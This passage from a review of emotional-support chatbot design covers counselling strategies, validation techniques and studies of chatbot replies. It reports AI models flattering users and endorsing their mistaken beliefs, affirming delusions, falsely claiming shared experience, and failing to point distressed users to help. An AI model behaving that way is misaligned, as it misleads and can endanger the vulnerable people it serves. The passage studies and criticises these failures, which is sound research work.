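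Before writing each message, supporters chose one of eight strategies. Questions were the most common (20.9% of messages), followed by a catch-all category that included pleasantries (18.1%), affirmation and reassurance (16.1%), and suggestions (15.6%). The rest were self-disclosure, reflection of feelings, information and restatement. Questions were most common early in conversations and suggestions came later, while the share of comforting messages stayed fairly constant.

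Liu and colleagues made one large change to Hill's model by replacing insight with "comforting", because reinterpreting someone's feelings is difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. This was a reasonable precaution with online workers, but it removed the stage closest to reframing, which reduced distress in Nils and Rimé's film experiment when comfort alone did not. Later researchers have sometimes overlooked the change. For example, *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus* attributes "Exploration—Comfort—Action" to Hill herself.

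In the collected conversations, average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, but a fall of at least one point was one of the criteria for including a conversation.

The models that Liu and colleagues trained provide a better test of timing. One predicted a suitable strategy from the conversation so far and then wrote a message to match. Another picked strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the first model 56 times and the random one 36 times, with the rest ties. People also preferred it for helpful suggestions (48 to 27) and for exploring the problem (54 to 37). Its lead on comforting (47 to 39) was small enough to be chance. Timing therefore seems to matter more for questions and advice than for comforting, which fits the steady share of comforting messages in the human conversations.

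The models were very small by current standards. An example that Liu and colleagues present as a success also shows a weakness in the labels. A user worn out by a friend's drinking wonders about cutting off contact for a while. After only a few messages about the friend, the model calls this a great idea, under the label "affirmation and reassurance". Later, under "self-disclosure", it claims to have been in the same situation, which could be true of a human supporter but not of a chatbot.

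ESConv is still in use. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* keeps ESConv's three stages but does not treat them as a fixed sequence. *ESC-Skills* (2026) replaces the eight strategies with 17 more specific actions and groups them by the state the person was in when the supporter used them. It also draws on 196 failed conversations, so a model can learn from mistimed moves as well as good ones.

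### Looking back and moving forward

With each message, crisis counsellors choose whether to respond to what the person has just said or steer the conversation towards a way of coping. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) introduces a measure of this balance and applies it to conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American service that people in crisis can contact by text message.

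Their measure uses the predictability of the surrounding messages to estimate whether a counsellor's message moves the conversation forward or looks back at what the person has already said. When a counsellor asks whether someone has "confided to anyone", the replies tend to be about a sister or a friend. Because the range of likely replies is narrow, the question counts as moving the conversation forward. "Sounds frustrating" can draw almost any reply, but it counts as looking back because it nearly always follows a description of something frustrating.

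To calculate this for a phrase, the researchers collected the messages that came just before it and those that came just after. They converted each message into a list of numbers, so that messages about similar things lay close together. They then measured how widely each set spread around its centre. The phrase's orientation is

Ω = σ<sub>before</sub> − σ<sub>after</sub>

where each σ is the average distance from the centre. If the earlier messages have a spread of 0.8 and the replies 0.6, Ω is +0.2 and the phrase points forward. A negative Ω means that it looks back. A sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of its phrases.

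The scores matched what counsellors learn in training. Reflections scored as backward-looking, questions about coping as forward-looking, and requests for more detail in between. Conversations generally became more forward-looking as they went on. About a third of all messages contained both a backward-looking sentence and a forward-looking one.

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil then compared the scores with two rough signs of success, texters' ratings and conversation length, in 234,433 conversations. There was more looking back in conversations that texters rated helpful than in those they rated unhelpful. But the longest conversations had weaker forward moves, which may mean they had stalled. The service's training material describes texters who ruminate and resist ending the conversation.

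A difficult conversation might both lower the rating and change the counsellor's style. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared counsellors, since the service assigns texters to them automatically. They measured each counsellor's style in one half of their conversations and the results in the other half. Counsellors who looked back more were rated helpful more often (d = 0.30), and those who made weaker forward moves had longer conversations (d = 0.54).

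These results are a reason to combine listening with advice, but they do not establish how much of each is best. Only 26% of conversations received a rating, and 89% of those ratings were favourable. A conversation may run long because it is stuck or because the person badly needs the time. As in Nils and Rimé's experiment, people may also value a conversation that leaves their problem unchanged.

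### Cues for moving on

Clinical teaching and the research above suggest several cues for when to move from listening to practical help. These cues can guide judgement, but they have not been tested as a checklist.

An explicit request is the clearest sign that someone wants advice. Questions are still needed, because, as Feng points out, advice given without them may repeat something the person has already tried. One quick question is usually enough to avoid that.

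A deadline, such as a form due on Friday, can justify moving from listening to practical help even when the user has not asked for advice. The chatbot can mention the date and let the user decide when to discuss it.

A person who tells the same story again may be stuck, or may feel that the listener missed the point the first time. Staff at Crisis Text Line told Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil that some conversations run long for the second reason. A chatbot could therefore first summarize what the person has said and ask what it missed. If the person agrees with the summary but then repeats the story, the chatbot should ask what would make tomorrow easier.

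A chatbot should offer practical help with a lasting symptom even if the user mentions it only in passing. Diagnostic manuals use two weeks as the minimum length of a depressive episode. If a user has slept badly for two weeks, that is long enough for the chatbot to ask about mood, appetite and daily life, and to suggest a doctor, although bad sleep alone does not amount to depression.

Any sign of danger overrides the usual order. Crisis Text Line trains its counsellors to begin assessing risk immediately when a texter may be suicidal. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that counsellors moved these conversations forward more strongly at the start than they did other conversations. They also looked back more strongly throughout, so they asked urgent questions without giving up empathy. Mental Health First Aid, a training course for the public, also puts checking for a crisis first.

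### "Do you want to be heard, or would you like ideas?"

When the cues are unclear, the chatbot can ask whether the user wants advice. The evidence for asking is indirect. Feng cites several studies in which people's willingness to receive advice influenced how they judged it, and asking is the simplest way to find out whether a user is willing.

Asking whether a user wants advice or just wants to be heard works best after the user has said enough to have a preference, and when either answer would be safe. In the first reply, the question can sound like a customer service menu. It also works poorly when the user is too upset to choose or has already made their preference clear. A user who only wants to talk at first may want a plan half an hour later, so the chatbot should not treat the first answer as permanent.

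A chatbot shouldn't offer a choice between listening and advice when the user is in danger. Someone who has taken an overdose might well prefer to be heard, but they need emergency help whichever option they pick. When danger is only possible, the chatbot's first task is to find out whether the person is safe. "I just want someone to listen" is a reasonable request about tone and pace, but the chatbot can't tell from it whether the person is safe.

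A milder version of the same problem arises when the user seems to have forgotten a deadline that the chatbot knows about. The chatbot should then mention the deadline when it offers the choice between talking and practical help: "We can talk about today for as long as you like. Would you rather sort out Friday's form first?"

### One conversation, three ways

In the opening message, the user says that their manager criticised them publicly, that they have slept badly for two weeks and that they can't face work tomorrow. The chatbot replies, "It's painful to be criticised in front of people you work with, especially when you're already exhausted. What did your manager say?" The chatbot validates the hurt without judging whether the criticism was fair. It asks only one question because a tired person is unlikely to answer several.

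The user explains that a client report went out with wrong figures, and that the manager held it up and called it careless. The message ends, "I can't do this any more." The chatbot replies, "Having a mistake held up in front of everyone sounds humiliating. When you say you can't do this any more, do you mean the job, or have you had thoughts of ending your life?" The first sentence is a reflection. The second asks what the user means, which the chatbot should not guess, because thoughts of suicide would change the rest of the conversation.

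The user means the job and has had no such thoughts. They began sleeping badly when a colleague left and they took over all her clients. The corrected report is due at noon tomorrow. The chatbot then summarises: "So you've been doing two people's work, you've stopped sleeping, and this report went wrong in the middle of it. Is that right? We can talk more about today, or start with what's due at noon." The summary gives the user a chance to correct the chatbot's understanding, and the offer lets them choose what to do next while reminding them of the deadline.

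"Yes, exactly," the user writes. "Ideas please. I don't know how to walk in there." The user has now given permission for advice, so the chatbot offers one suggestion and asks for a reaction: "You could email your manager tonight to say the corrected report will be there by noon, and ask for ten minutes afterwards to talk about your workload. How does that sound?" The suggestion depends on the deadline and the extra clients, which the user hadn't mentioned in the opening message.

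The user likes the email but is afraid of crying in the meeting. The chatbot replies, "That's understandable after today. You could ask to talk on Thursday instead, and I can help you write the email now. Two weeks of bad sleep is also worth a call to your doctor this week." The reply validates the new worry, changes the plan to suit it, and returns to the sleep problem, which had been set aside during the discussion of work.

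Suppose instead that the chatbot gives advice too early. Its first reply offers eight ways to sleep better and a template for a formal complaint about unfair treatment. The user fills in the template and sends it at eleven that night, before either of them has mentioned what happens at noon. In the complaint, the user calls the criticism baseless, although the figures were wrong, and leaves out the doubled workload, which was their best argument.

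Chatbots have tended to make this mistake. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models. Depending on the model, 64–89% of replies contained advice and only 25–34% contained a question. In a separate set of conversations, 42% of human supporters' replies contained a question.

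In the late version, the chatbot gives the same good first reply, but every later reply repeats the first sentence in different words. It says that the report was humiliating, that the extra clients are a heavy load, and that the noon deadline must feel like a lot of pressure. When the user says "I can't do this any more", the chatbot offers sympathy but doesn't ask a question. The user describes the meeting twice more, then says goodnight at half past twelve, grateful but without having corrected the report. The chatbot could have recovered at any point after the deadline came up by asking whether the user wanted to start on the report.

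## Validating a feeling without endorsing a mistaken belief

In the example conversation, the user called the manager's criticism completely unfair, then mentioned a few messages later that the report contained wrong figures. A chatbot that had agreed the criticism was unfair would have had to retract that or keep defending a claim it could no longer support. The user's humiliation was real whether or not the criticism was fair, and DBT has unusually detailed instructions for acknowledging such a feeling without settling that question.

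### Linehan's six levels of validation

Linehan described six levels of validation for DBT, each of which generally requires more of the helper than the one before. The examples here continue the conversation about the manager.

| Level | What the helper does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays full attention | "What happened after he held up the report?" |
| 2 | Reflects back accurately, without judging | "He called your work careless in front of the whole team." |
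| 3 | Puts into words something the person has not said | "I wonder if you're also worried about what your colleagues think now." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by the person's history or physical state | "Your last boss sacked you after a meeting like that, so it makes sense that this one frightened you." |
| 5 | Explains the reaction by present circumstances | "Most people would dread going in the morning after that." |
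| 6 | Is genuine and treats the person as an equal | "The figures were wrong, and I think you can cope with talking about it." |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters most when a belief may be mistaken. At level 4, the reaction only has to follow from the person's past or physical state. If a dog bit a man when he was a child, his fear of the neighbour's spaniel is understandable even though the spaniel is harmless. At level 5, the helper says the reaction fits the present facts, so the helper has to know some of those facts. *The Levels of Validation in DBT* gives the example of telling someone that of course they feel devastated, because they have just lost their job. Telling them they never much liked the job would be invalidating.

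Teachers of DBT describe level 6 validation in different ways. *The Levels of Validation in DBT* describes it as showing that you would feel the same in the other person's place, which a chatbot cannot honestly claim. *Six Levels of Validation*, a handout, tells helpers not to be condescending or treat people as too fragile to handle reality. A chatbot can follow that advice, which rules out flattery.

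Linehan's rule is to validate only what is valid in a response. One message can contain a feeling, a belief and a plan, and each may be valid or invalid separately. Suppose the user writes, "I felt humiliated, he invented those errors, and I'm going to have a few drinks so I can sleep." The humiliation fits what happened. The accusation is false if the figures were wrong. Drinking makes sense as a way to fall asleep, but it will probably make the rest of the night worse. A helper can validate the humiliation and the wish for sleep without validating the accusation or the drinking. The handout calls this looking for the "grain of truth" in a response.

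### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna validates only the feeling and how often it also endorses the belief. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies on nine behaviours, and 8,930 replies received scores from both.

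The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding scores that tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups of behaviours. The examples below are again replies to the user with the critical manager.

| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Emotional validation | Names the feeling as understandable | "It makes sense that you feel humiliated." |
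| Soothing | Regulatory containment | Helps the user calm down | "You don't have to solve all of this tonight." |
| Soothing | Esteem support | Affirms the user's worth or effort | "It took effort to keep working on so little sleep." |
| Reframing | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another explanation | "He may have had an angry client on the phone." |
| Reframing | Psychoeducation | Supplies general psychological knowledge | "Criticism feels harsher when you're short of sleep." |
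| Reframing | Moral discordance | Contradicts the user's judgement of blame | "Pointing out an error isn't unfair in itself." |
| Endorsing | Appraisal endorsement | States a guess about motives or the future as fact | "He wanted to embarrass you." |
| Endorsing | Moral concordance | Agrees with the user's judgement of blame | "He was wrong to treat you like that." |
| Endorsing | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotional intensity | "I'm appalled. That was cruel." |

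Moral concordance includes agreeing with users who blame themselves. If the user had written "It's all my fault, I'm useless", a reply that accepted this would endorse the belief, even though it wouldn't flatter the user.

Endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing (a correlation of 0.04), so the warmth of a reply barely predicts whether it also takes the user's side. Soothing and reframing were more closely related (0.31). Each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in 80–93% of replies, each reframing behaviour in 68–85% and each endorsing behaviour in 19–40%. The soothing figures may be slightly too high, because the rubric counts emotional validation as present if the reply refers to the user's emotional state at all. Its example of the weakest grade is a reply telling the user that they are probably overreacting.

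The friend and therapist prompts both made the model more soothing than it was without instructions, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. But the friend prompt raised endorsing by 0.21 standard deviations and lowered reframing by 0.08, while the therapist prompt lowered endorsing by 0.10 and raised reframing by 0.22. These shifts are small on average. The share of replies that stated guesses about motives or the future as fact was 13 percentage points higher with the friend prompt than with the therapist prompt, and the share that agreed with the user's moral judgement was 7 points higher. Emotional amplification did not reliably differ between the two, and the friend usually agreed in a calm, measured tone.

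The model endorsed people who were venting more than people asking for advice (by 0.31 standard deviations), and the gap between friend and therapist was also wider for people who were venting. Venting posts contained more all-or-nothing language, so the model agreed most with the users who qualified their accounts least.

Chi and colleagues also asked 94 US adults to judge replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. Two clinically trained experts had rated 60 of the same replies. Both experts identified the same 30 instances of endorsing behaviour, but a majority of the lay raters caught only 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42–75%), compared with 86% of the soothing behaviours that both experts had marked. The lay raters also found replies from the three prompts about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist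 on a scale from 0 to 4. User ratings have other limits, but this one matters particularly to a developer who wants to know whether a friendlier persona is safe.

Even the experts found endorsement hard to judge. Their kappa was 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing. Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances on which both experts agreed, although these were probably clearer than most. Because the experts' agreement was low, the exact rates of endorsement are less reliable than the direction of the differences, which both LLM judges reproduced.

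The researchers tested only first replies and did not measure what happened afterwards. An endorsement might strengthen a grievance, or the user might ignore it. Endorsement is also sometimes justified, and the scores do not distinguish those cases from the ones where it is not.

### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

Comfort can do harm even when everything the helper says is true. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have recurring unwanted thoughts, called obsessions, and feel driven to repeat certain acts, called compulsions, to relieve the anxiety. Familiar compulsions include hand-washing and checking locks, but another is asking for reassurance, which a chatbot can easily end up providing.

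Suppose a man drives over a bump on his way home and begins to fear that he has hit a cyclist. He asks a chatbot, which tells him that he would almost certainly have noticed. His anxiety falls, but twenty minutes later he wonders whether the radio might have covered the sound. He asks again, and the chatbot explains why that is unlikely too. Each answer brings relief, so he learns to ask again whenever he has a doubt, and he never finds out that the anxiety would have passed without an answer. He wants complete certainty, which no answer can provide, so every explanation gives him another detail to doubt.

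The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, works against this cycle. The therapist helps the person face the thought and hold back from the compulsion until the anxiety eases. Therapists also often ask relatives to stop giving reassurance. Unlike a relative, who eventually gets tired, a chatbot will answer at any hour, and in a new conversation it may have no record of the person's earlier questions. In Purohit and Heuer's interviews, people with mental health conditions said they found chatbots useful for intrusive thoughts, but it would help to know how many were using them for repeated reassurance.

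A better reply to the man's fourth question would validate his distress without trying to resolve his doubt: "This fear has come back several times tonight, and it's exhausting not to feel sure. I don't think another answer from me would keep it away for long. Could you leave the question unanswered for ten minutes, then tell me what happens to the anxiety?" If he has a therapist, the chatbot can ask what they have agreed he should do when he feels the urge to check.

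A chatbot should still answer the first question directly. It cannot diagnose OCD from repetition alone, and someone who asks three times about a new lump in their breast needs to see a doctor rather than learn to tolerate uncertainty. The argument comes from clinical work with people, and applying it to chatbots is an inference. Still, it shows why reassurance is different from validation. The man's fear is understandable every time he asks, but telling him it is unfounded helps less each time.

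### Agreement with delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Clinicians who treat psychosis try to acknowledge how the experience feels without agreeing with the belief, an approach called non-collusive empathy. They also avoid bluntly contradicting the belief, because that can make the person defensive and damage the relationship. Instead, they steer the conversation towards coping, safety and professional care.

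Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested whether chatbots can do the same. They built 30 fictional users from 40 published accounts of people whose delusions had involved a chatbot. One was a 22-year-old barista who had recently broken up with her partner and stopped eating proper meals. She was only distressed in some conversations, but in others she also believed that she did not need food because the AI filled her up emotionally.

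A language model played each user in both versions. In each version, the user began with the same untroubled messages and then became more distressed on the same schedule, ending with thoughts of harming themselves or someone else. The delusions were about a love affair with the chatbot, a conscious or godlike AI, or a divine mission. In all, the researchers generated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six chatbots, and an LLM judge scored every reply. The versions were designed to differ only in the delusion, so comparing them can show its effect.

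Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed delusional content in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53–61%. When the conversation contained no delusion, all six chatbots stayed below 6%.

The weaker models were also less likely to direct delusional users to help when they most needed it. During the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or social support at least once in 66% of the ordinary conversations and 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. These models often did not suggest support even though they could identify the user's distress. When asked to assess it before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate in 88% or more of turns in this phase, with or without the delusion. The strongest models, by contrast, offered help more often when the user was delusional.

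Aquilina and colleagues attribute the failure to chatbots accepting one premise after another. In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that went along with the user's premise were associated with fewer suggestions of help (r = −0.44). In ordinary conversations, they were associated with slightly more (r = 0.26), since the premise was usually true, such as a break-up. Long runs of emotional validation, however, were associated with fewer suggestions of help in both. Validation without agreement is therefore safer than agreement, but a chatbot that only validates may still fail to direct someone to help. These are correlations, and a model that is poor at one task may simply be poor at the other.

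Having the model assess the user's distress before each reply reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations but helped little when the user was delusional. The model did better when it checked for delusional beliefs and then wrote itself a recommendation for how to respond. But this depended on the model spotting the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns that contained one.

Because the study used simulated users, it cannot show whether a reply would make a real person's psychosis worse. It also left out persecutory delusions, such as a belief that neighbours are plotting against the person, which are common in clinical practice. These are particularly hard for a chatbot to handle because neighbours sometimes do mistreat people. The weakest models were small and do not power the most popular chatbots, although anyone can build a companion app on them cheaply.

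A model can avoid agreeing with a mistaken belief and still dismiss the feeling behind it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 for dismissing emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2), though human raters agreed poorly on that measure. A reply that validates the barista's feeling without endorsing her belief might be: "You've been very lonely since the break-up, and I can see why talking here is a comfort. But I can't take the place of food, and going days without a proper meal is dangerous. Who could come and eat with you tonight?" The chatbot should then help her contact a doctor, since she may be unwell and undernourished.

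### Whether training for warmth makes models agree

Developers want support chatbots to sound kind, but some evidence suggests that training them to do so makes them less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, training them further on examples from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the content the same.

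The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 12.1 when a message combined a mistaken belief with emotion. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agreement.

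Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the training examples contain, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, neutral style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Using a system prompt to tell a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than fine-tuning did.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and added a control they thought was missing, training models on the original ChatGPT replies with no change of tone. This also made models worse. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 percentage points whether it was trained on the original replies or the warm ones. A DeepSeek model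 lost 27 points on school mathematics with the original replies and 23 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual tests.

The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about ten times as many conversations, which may have harmed general performance more and hidden a smaller effect of tone. Their original replies came from an early ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold replies used by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose cold-trained models may therefore have learned from better text. Shi and colleagues also found that warm training lowered two of the three models' scores on trivia questions more than neutral training did. General harm to performance does not obviously explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found a wider gap when users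 were sad.

Both groups agree that applying warmth everywhere is not the best approach. Shi and colleagues matched the training examples to the tasks and varied the tone, using warmth for emotional support and firmness when a user pressed for agreement. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B was somewhat less sycophantic, but it still gave the sycophantic answer to more than 90% of the questions in the test.

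### Accuracy without coldness

The opposite mistake is to make a chatbot so careful about facts that it ignores the person. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored the two failures separately. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user exchanged five messages with a model, often pressing it to agree. An LLM judge recorded whether the model gave way without good reason and whether it acknowledged what the user had shared.

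With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models tested, all from 2026, failed on sycophancy in 26–64% of the relevant scenarios, while seven of them failed on validation in 5.5% or fewer. A prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy greatly reduced sycophancy but made replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

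The researchers then wrote a prompt asking for both firmness about facts and proportionate warmth. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 24.9%, and each of the four models tested failed on validation in at most 2 of 110 scenarios. They had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. But the result is evidence that much of the apparent conflict between honesty and warmth comes from asking a model for only one of them.

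In these conversations, 94% of the sycophancy failures the judge cited came after the first reply. Chi and colleagues' figures for first replies may therefore understate how much a model endorses after a user repeats a grievance several times. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, though, and real users will often press less hard.

### What agreement does to users

Endorsement is harder to justify if it changes what people intend to do as well as how they feel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models still affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

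In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, the people it had sided with felt more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

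In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its content. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI. So a developer cannot make an endorsement harmless by delivering it in a cooler voice. There was also no sign that warmth itself makes people less willing to make amends.

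Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so the difference could have arisen because agreement hardened people's views, because disapproval made them reconsider, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic AI with an impartial AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their tests, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies used different measures, but this result suggests that disapproval may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

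Longer use had small effects on people's relationships in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 participants. Those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the impartial one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people.

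Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. A chatbot that validates a user's anger without saying who was to blame may therefore seem to take the user's side. When the facts are uncertain, the chatbot should say so.

### When the grievance is justified

A serious objection to this caution is that some users really have been mistreated, and a chatbot that will discuss only their feelings treats them as unreliable witnesses to their own lives. If a woman writes that her partner hit her, "It makes sense that you feel hurt" is inadequate and "There may be another way to see this" is worse. Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* makes a related argument about therapy. A person with panic disorder who mistakes a racing heart for a heart attack has a thought to correct, but helping people rethink their interpretation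 is a poor response to distress caused by discrimination or other systemic mistreatment.

Linehan's rule supports the objection, because it also requires the helper to validate whatever is valid. Psychiatric Times advises clinicians to validate at the highest level possible. For someone with a bullying manager, that means level 5, which ties their fear to what the manager is doing now. A level 4 reply about their difficult childhood would imply that the fear has no present cause. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be right when someone has treated the user unfairly.

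A chatbot hears only one side and cannot investigate, but it does not need a court's standard of proof. If a user reports that their partner hit them, the chatbot can say "He had no right to hit you" and turn to their safety. Believing a false report in that conversation would usually do little harm, while doubting a true one could stop the person from seeking help again. The standard should be higher when the user wants to act against somebody else. Before helping to write a complaint that accuses a colleague of deliberate sabotage, the chatbot should ask what the user saw and limit the draft to that.

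It also helps if the chatbot judges only the conduct the user describes, not the other person's motives or character. If a user says a colleague mocked their accent in a meeting, the chatbot can call that discriminatory, but the account doesn't establish that the colleague hates people like them. A user who has been disbelieved before may take this restraint as more disbelief. The chatbot can reduce that risk by agreeing plainly with what the account establishes before it mentions anything uncertain.

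Pulipaka and colleagues provide some reassurance that models can respond to good evidence. In some of their scenarios, the user presented evidence that should have changed the model's position, and no model kept its original position in any of the 16 runs.

### Three replies to one accusation

Suppose the user whose manager criticised them writes, "He's trying to force me out." The chatbot should validate the fear whether or not the belief is true, but what it says about the belief should depend on the evidence.

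The belief is justified if the user pastes in an email, sent to them by mistake, in which the manager tells a colleague that he will keep up the pressure until the user resigns. The chatbot could reply, "You were right about this. He says he wants you to resign, and it's wrong to treat anyone that way. No wonder you're frightened. I'd keep the email and talk to a union rep or employment adviser before answering him." The reply agrees about the motive because the manager has stated it himself, and offering innocent explanations now would be insulting.

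The user's belief that the manager wants to push them out is uncertain if their only evidence is the public criticism and two meetings the manager didn't invite them to. A suitable reply would be, "I can see why you're afraid for your job after that meeting and being left out of two more. He may be trying to push you out, or there may be another reason. I can't tell from what you've described. Has he said anything about your role?" Because the chatbot says it does not know, the user is less likely to mistake its sympathy for agreement.

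As an example of a false belief, suppose the user adds, "He made up those errors to get rid of me," and pastes in the report, whose total leaves out the figures for March. The chatbot could reply, "It sounds humiliating to have that held up in front of everyone, and you can tell him so. But he didn't make up the errors, because the total does leave out March. I still can't tell whether he wants you gone. Shall we correct the total first?" The correction is brief, easy to find, and limited to the claim that the report disproves.

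If the user answers, "I thought you were on my side," the chatbot has no new evidence and so no reason to change its position. It can say, "I do want this to go well for you, and this is hard to hear after the day you've had. The March figures are still missing, and I'd like to help you add them before he sees it again."

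## Recognising and reducing formulaic empathy

Formulaic empathy is supportive language that repeats the same sequence of tactics whatever the person needs. A chatbot's replies can be formulaic even when they validate feelings and avoid endorsing false beliefs. The pattern is hard to spot in a single reply, which may be kind, accurate and well written. Researchers have found it by labelling what each part of a reply does and comparing the labels across thousands of replies.

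### Ten tactics and a string of letters

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the language of supportive replies into ten tactics. They started with a list from psychological research and revised it while three raters labelled real replies phrase by phrase. The examples below are replies to the user whose manager criticised them in public.

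| Tactic | Letter in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry that happened." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "He called you careless in front of the whole team." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would dread going in after that." |
| Empowerment | E | "You'll get through tomorrow." |
| Advice | A | "Ask him for ten minutes in private." |
| Information | I | "Criticism is harder to shrug off after bad sleep." |
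| Reappraisal | R | "One bad report doesn't make you bad at your job." |
| Questioning | none | "What did he say?" |
| Self-disclosure | none | "My first boss did that to me too." |
| Assistance | none | "I can help you write the email." |

Once every phrase has a label, a reply can be written as a string of letters, with several pieces of advice in a row counted as one A. For example, if a chatbot says it is sorry (X), restates the criticism (P), calls the dread understandable (V), encourages the user (E), and finishes with three tips (A) and a fact about sleep (I), its reply is written as XPVEAI.

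The researchers then searched the strings for a template, using regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to find patterns in text. The template begins:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more in any order, and a question mark means at most one. A reply that fits the pattern may open with sympathy. It then paraphrases and validates, sometimes adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information, with more paraphrasing in between. The whole sequence XPVEAI fits. A reply that validates the user's dread and then asks what the manager said does not fit, because it contains no advice or information.

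The full template continues with `[VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`, so the reply alternates between comfort and advice. Shorter replies also counted as matches if they completely fitted an earlier portion of the template.

In one example, GPT-4 Turbo answered someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It said it was sorry, restated the problem, called the person's passion for the game understandable, and gave six numbered strategies. The list began with time limits and ended with professional help, which it suggested only if the anger became too much to handle alone. The reply mentioned the self-harm but did not ask about it, although the person's answer should have determined which strategy came first.

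### How closely models follow the template

In their first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues took 101 Reddit posts and compared replies written by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field. The second study used 1,000 posts and a newer model from each of the three families, and a language model did the labelling. Its human replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words on each post.

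| Writers | Replies that matched the template | Share of a matching reply that the template covered |
|---|---|---|
| Models, first study | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| People with psychology degrees | 40% | 82% |
| Models, second study | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers had built the template from the replies in the first. Qwen's match with the template fell from 90% to 60% between the two generations of the model, so the template is not a fixed property of language models.

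In the first study, models and people used about the same number of different tactics per reply, between five and six, but the models chose the same ones more consistently. Between 89% and 99% of the models' replies contained advice, but only 11% of Llama's, 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 1% of Qwen's contained a question. In the second study, GPT-4o and the newer Llama gave advice in about 55% of replies, while paraphrasing and validation still appeared in nearly all of them.

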